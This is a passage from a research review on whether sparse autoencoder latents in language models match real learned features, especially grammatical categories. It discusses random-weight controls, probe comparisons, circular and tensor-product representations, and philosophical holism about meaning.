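*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs for trained Pythia models with SAEs for copies with random weights, which had learned nothing. A language model described a sample of latents from each SAE and then used the descriptions to judge which tokens the latents fired on. For the larger models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, these judgments were about as accurate for the random copies as for the trained models, so accurate judgments alone don't show that a latent reflects something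 the model learned. The judgments were close to chance only in a control that gave each word a new random vector every time it occurred.

A random network can do this well because it still passes on information about its input words. If "the" always enters as the same vector, an SAE may have a latent for "the" even after many random layers, and the description "fires on 'the'" will be correct. To check how specific the latents were, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased with depth. In the random copies, it tended to be lower and didn't increase in this way, so most of their latents probably responded to one or a few words.

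This matters most for closed classes, since a latent for "the" alone would cover a large share of English determiners. Repeating the part-of-speech study on a Llama model with random weights would be an obvious control. Since token embeddings predicted the tags as well as the latents did, the random model might score well too. Causal tests on agreement are safer, because a random network has no tendency to choose the correct verb form.

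*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tests SAEs on a trained model while keeping parts of the SAE random. With random decoder directions, the best single latent identified properties such as sentiment, topic and language with an average accuracy of 0.70, the same as in a fully trained SAE. The researchers suggest that in a dictionary of tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance. Studies that look for the best latent for a grammatical category should therefore compare it with the best latent in a partly random SAE.

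Their broader claim that partly random SAEs match trained ones is less convincing. It depends largely on a version in which the decoder directions could move during training, as long as they kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting directions. This still allows a lot of learning, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can also have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that starting direction. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma-2-2b's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. When the decoder directions were completely fixed, the SAE explained 58% of the variance, compared with 85% for the fully trained one, and did worse on a test of causal editing.

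Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known directions that varied greatly in frequency. A TopK SAE recovered 43% of the directions, and three other designs recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. This gives some reason to expect SAEs to find common categories like the plural, but less reason to expect them to find rare constructions like cleft sentences.

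### Latents against ordinary probes

Latents could still be useful if they made a category easier to detect. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this on 113 classification tasks, mostly with Gemma-2-9B, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They selected the latents whose average activations differed most between the two classes and trained a probe on them. For comparison, they used five standard methods to train probes on the original activation vectors.

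They then imagined a researcher who tries several methods and keeps the one that does best on validation data. With SAE probes available, this researcher would have chosen one for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result on new data would have been slightly worse than without them. SAE probes also did no better on average when there were few training examples, when one class was much rarer than the other, or when some labels were wrong.

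In a further test, SAE probes often did worse than ordinary probes on texts that differed systematically from the training texts, for example by being in another language. However, one of these tasks, detecting the phrase "living room", gives some support to single latents. On the changed texts, a probe on the latent whose description seemed most relevant did slightly better than a probe on eight latents, probably because some of the eight had nothing to do with living rooms. One, for instance, responded to materials in scientific experiments.

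Few of the study's tasks are grammatical, so it provides little direct evidence about grammar. But its main result is consistent with the part-of-speech study, in which a probe on the original vectors outperformed one on the latents. A probe is trained on labelled examples of a category and can use any direction, while an SAE learns its directions without those labels. This puts latents at a disadvantage in detecting known categories, but we can't infer from it which directions the model itself uses.

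### Representations that need more than one dimension

A latent has one direction and one activation strength. That suits a property that is present or absent, or that varies in degree, but some information may have a more complicated shape. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Joshua Engels and colleagues describe a circle for the days of the week. In Mistral 7B, an open model, the vectors for the seven days form clusters at the corners of a heptagon. If Monday is at 0 degrees and each following day is about 51 degrees further on, the coordinates are:

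| Day | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

The first coordinate alone can't distinguish Tuesday from Sunday. There is also no single direction for "two days later", because going from Monday to Wednesday means adding (−1.22, 0.97), while going from Tuesday to Thursday means adding (−1.52, −0.35). A rotation by two steps works for every day, but it needs both coordinates. An SAE could have a separate, accurate latent for each day, but the order of the days would be visible only in the relations between the latents' directions.

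Seven separate clusters are weaker evidence for a two-dimensional representation than a continuous circle would be, because seven latents, one for each cluster, could describe them. The team therefore tested phrases like "very late on Monday". The representations of these phrases shifted towards the next day, and those of phrases with "very early" shifted towards the previous day.

*Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) examines whether ordinary text shows the same movement around the circle, or whether the context shifts all seven days together, which could place "Monday" between two corners without any movement around the circle. To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers took web texts that end in a weekday and replaced that word with each of the seven days in turn. The title indicates that they favor viewing the days as spokes rather than points on a continuous ring. If so, a latent for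 each day is a more natural description.

Most grammatical categories are weak candidates for a circle. Singular and plural need only one dimension. First, second and third person could form a triangle in two dimensions, but they have no cyclical order. One latent per person would describe them well. Tense is a better candidate in languages with separate past tenses for today, yesterday and the distant past. Those tenses might lie along a curve, with expressions such as "late last night" between two of them. No study discussed here has looked for such a curve in a grammatical category.

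### Words bound to positions

Sentence structure raises a different problem, because a model has to represent which word has which role. "Dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs" contain the same words and roles, so adding up the word and role vectors would give the same total for both. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Enyan Zhang and Thomas McCoy test an older proposal that solves this problem. It combines each word (the "filler") with its role by a tensor product, which multiplies every number in the word's vector by every number in the role's vector.

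Suppose that "dogs" is (1, 2), "cats" is (3, 1), the subject role is (1, 1) and the object role is (1, −1). Leaving out the verb, the two sentences are:

| Sentence | Subject pairing | Object pairing | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs chase cats | (1, 1, 2, 2) | (3, −3, 1, −1) | (4, −2, 3, 1) |
| Cats chase dogs | (3, 3, 1, 1) | (1, −1, 2, −2) | (4, 2, 3, −1) |

The sums differ, and each word can be recovered. For the first sentence, averaging the first two numbers, then the last two, gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and (3 + 1)/2 = 2, which is the vector for the subject, "dogs". Halving the difference within each pair gives 3 and 1, the vector for "cats".

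If models work like this, a grammatical role doesn't correspond to a single direction. In the example, every subject has the form (a, a, b, b), so subjects lie in a plane. A word with the vector (2, −1) would become (2, 2, −1, −1) as a subject, which is at right angles to "dogs" as a subject. A general latent for subjects would then be possible only if the word vectors shared a component, such as one for "noun". The subject latents that Hanna and Mueller found in Pythia might depend on such a component.

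An SAE could instead have a latent for each pairing of a word with a role, but 50,000 nouns and ten roles would require 500,000 latents. The tensor product needs only 50,010 vectors, one for each noun and one for each role.

Zhang and McCoy tested the idea on sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", using 77 occupations and five verbs. They analysed the vector at the final full stop in three language models, and the single vector that represents the whole text in three embedding models. The tensor products explained 64% to 74% of the variance in the language models and at least 90% in the embedding models.

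They then compared three kinds of SAE on the 159 pairings in their sentences. A TopK SAE was trained without information about the pairings, a supervised SAE was trained with the pairings as labels, and they constructed a third directly from the tensor products. The score is the probability that a latent is more active on a sentence with its pairing than on one without it, so 50% is chance.

| Model | TopK (%) | Supervised (%) | Constructed (%) |
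|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 72.5 | 99.99 | 99.8 |
| EmbeddingGemma | 92.6 | 97.3 | 99.98 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 80.8 | 99.4 | 99.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.1 | 99.8 | 94.9 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 94.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 97.9 | 99.5 | 99.9 |

The TopK scores are harder to interpret than they look. For the last three models, the researchers selected the TopK SAE that scored best on this measure on validation data, so the labels influenced the choice. They also matched each latent to the pairing it fitted best and averaged over latents, so a dictionary could get a high score even if many pairings had no latent. A high score also doesn't guarantee precision. An occupation is the subject of about one sentence in 77. A latent that fired equally strongly on all of these sentences and on 4% of the others would score 98%, but only a quarter of its firings would be correct.

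The strongest evidence for the filler-role account is that it extends to new combinations. When Zhang and McCoy withheld some nouns as subjects and others as objects, their approximation explained 95% of the variance in the embedding models on sentences with the withheld pairings, compared with 97% on other sentences. There would be no reason to expect this if each pairing had its own unrelated latent.

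They also used the tensor products to calculate how a language model's activations should change if "actor" replaced "linguist" as the subject. Patching in the calculated vectors had almost exactly the same effect as patching in the real ones. But the subject is always the second word in these sentences, so the "role" might be a position in the word order rather than a grammatical function. Training the approximation on both active and passive sentences would help distinguish these two possibilities.

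### Are grammatical categories single things?

A mismatch between latents and categories may also come from the categories. Linguists often treat a category as a bundle of properties that usually occur together. The English plural combines an ending, a type of agreement and a meaning, but some nouns have only part of the bundle:

| Noun | Has a final "s" | Takes a plural verb | Refers to more than one thing |
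|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| police | No | Yes | Yes |
| scissors | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily |
| news | Yes | No | Not necessarily |

A model with a separate latent for each column would represent these nouns more accurately than one with a single latent for "plural". No single latent would then match the traditional category perfectly, but nothing would be wrong with the SAE or the model.

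Word classes can be bundles too. Noam Chomsky analyzed nouns as "+N, −V", verbs as "−N, +V", and adjectives as "+N, +V". A latent for "+N" would fire on both nouns and adjectives, so it would fail the exclusivity test for either class even though it matched a grammatical property exactly. This might be one reason the latents for adjectives in Llama often fire on nouns.

Other categories have clear members and borderline ones. "Singing" behaves largely like a noun in "her singing of the anthem", but in "her singing the anthem loudly" it takes an object and an adverb, as a verb does. A treebank has to give each word one tag. If a latent were half as active on "singing" as on "song", it would seem to make mistakes when compared with those tags, although it might be tracking how noun-like each word is.

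These possibilities should not be used to explain away every failed match. With enough latents, one can always invent a property for each one to represent. A split is more convincing if linguists already had a reason to expect it, if it recurs in SAEs trained with other seeds, and if the latents affect different behaviours. For the plural, changing a latent for agreement should affect the verb after "police", but changing a latent for the ending should not.

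### Do latents undermine holism about meaning?

Philosophers debate the related question of whether word meanings have parts. According to holism, a word's meaning depends on its relations to other words. Language models seem to fit this view because they place words with similar meanings close together. SAEs suggest an alternative in which the meaning of "king" consists of components such as "male", "royal" and "leader". In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) defends the holistic interpretation against this alternative.

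He first rejects the argument that because latents add up to a word's vector, they must be parts of its meaning, since a part of a representation need not be a part of what the representation stands for. If we printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten strips, many strips would be interchangeable and we could reassemble the words from them, but the strips would not be parts of the words' meanings.

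Grindrod then examines the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*, to which four latents from Bricken and colleagues' SAE contribute noticeably. One responds to forms of "grow", another to words ending in "-ing", a third to contexts that predict "me" or "myself", and the fourth to physical verbs. The "grow" latent seems to carry nearly all of the word's core meaning, so the SAE has hardly broken that meaning down into simpler parts. The result looks more promising for a linguist, because the SAE separates the verb "grow" from its ending.

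He thinks larger dictionaries don't help the alternative view. They have up to 34 million latents, many more than a language has common words, so there is little pressure to find basic meanings. Absorption and combined latents such as "blue square" take the dictionary further from a list of basic meanings.

Grindrod concludes that latents can join the network of meanings as additional points next to words. This requires latents to be countable, but there is always another direction between any two directions. He replies that we shouldn't expect a meaningful latent halfway between "salt" and "air conditioning systems". That is plausible for unrelated topics, but he acknowledges that some meanings are continuous, such as how tall someone has to be to count as "tall". The days of the week may be another example, if "very late on Monday" lies between Monday and Tuesday.

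His argument is about meaning, so it doesn't settle most grammatical questions. A latent could control whether the model writes "is" or "are" without being part of the meaning of any word.

### Discovering categories that nobody has named

Most of the negative results concern categories that researchers already knew. Peng and colleagues argue in their position paper, first published in 2025, that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to detecting or changing known ones. This would explain why latents can do worse than probes on the 113 tasks and still be useful. A probe needs labelled examples, so it can't find a category that nobody has labelled.

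Linguistics offers some support for this view. Grammarians would not have proposed a latent that fires on the apostrophe in "let's" but not on the one in "don't", or one that tracks where a clause could end given only the words so far. But both distinctions make sense for a model that predicts the next word.

The problems with seeds and random networks also apply to discovery. A single SAE will miss many interpretable latents, and a convincing description doesn't prove that the model learned the pattern. Researchers could treat each new latent as a hypothesis, look for it in SAEs trained with other seeds and on untrained copies of the model, and then write new sentences that contain the suspected pattern. They can also use these sentences to train an ordinary probe. Even if the probe finds a better direction for the pattern, the latent will have helped them discover it.
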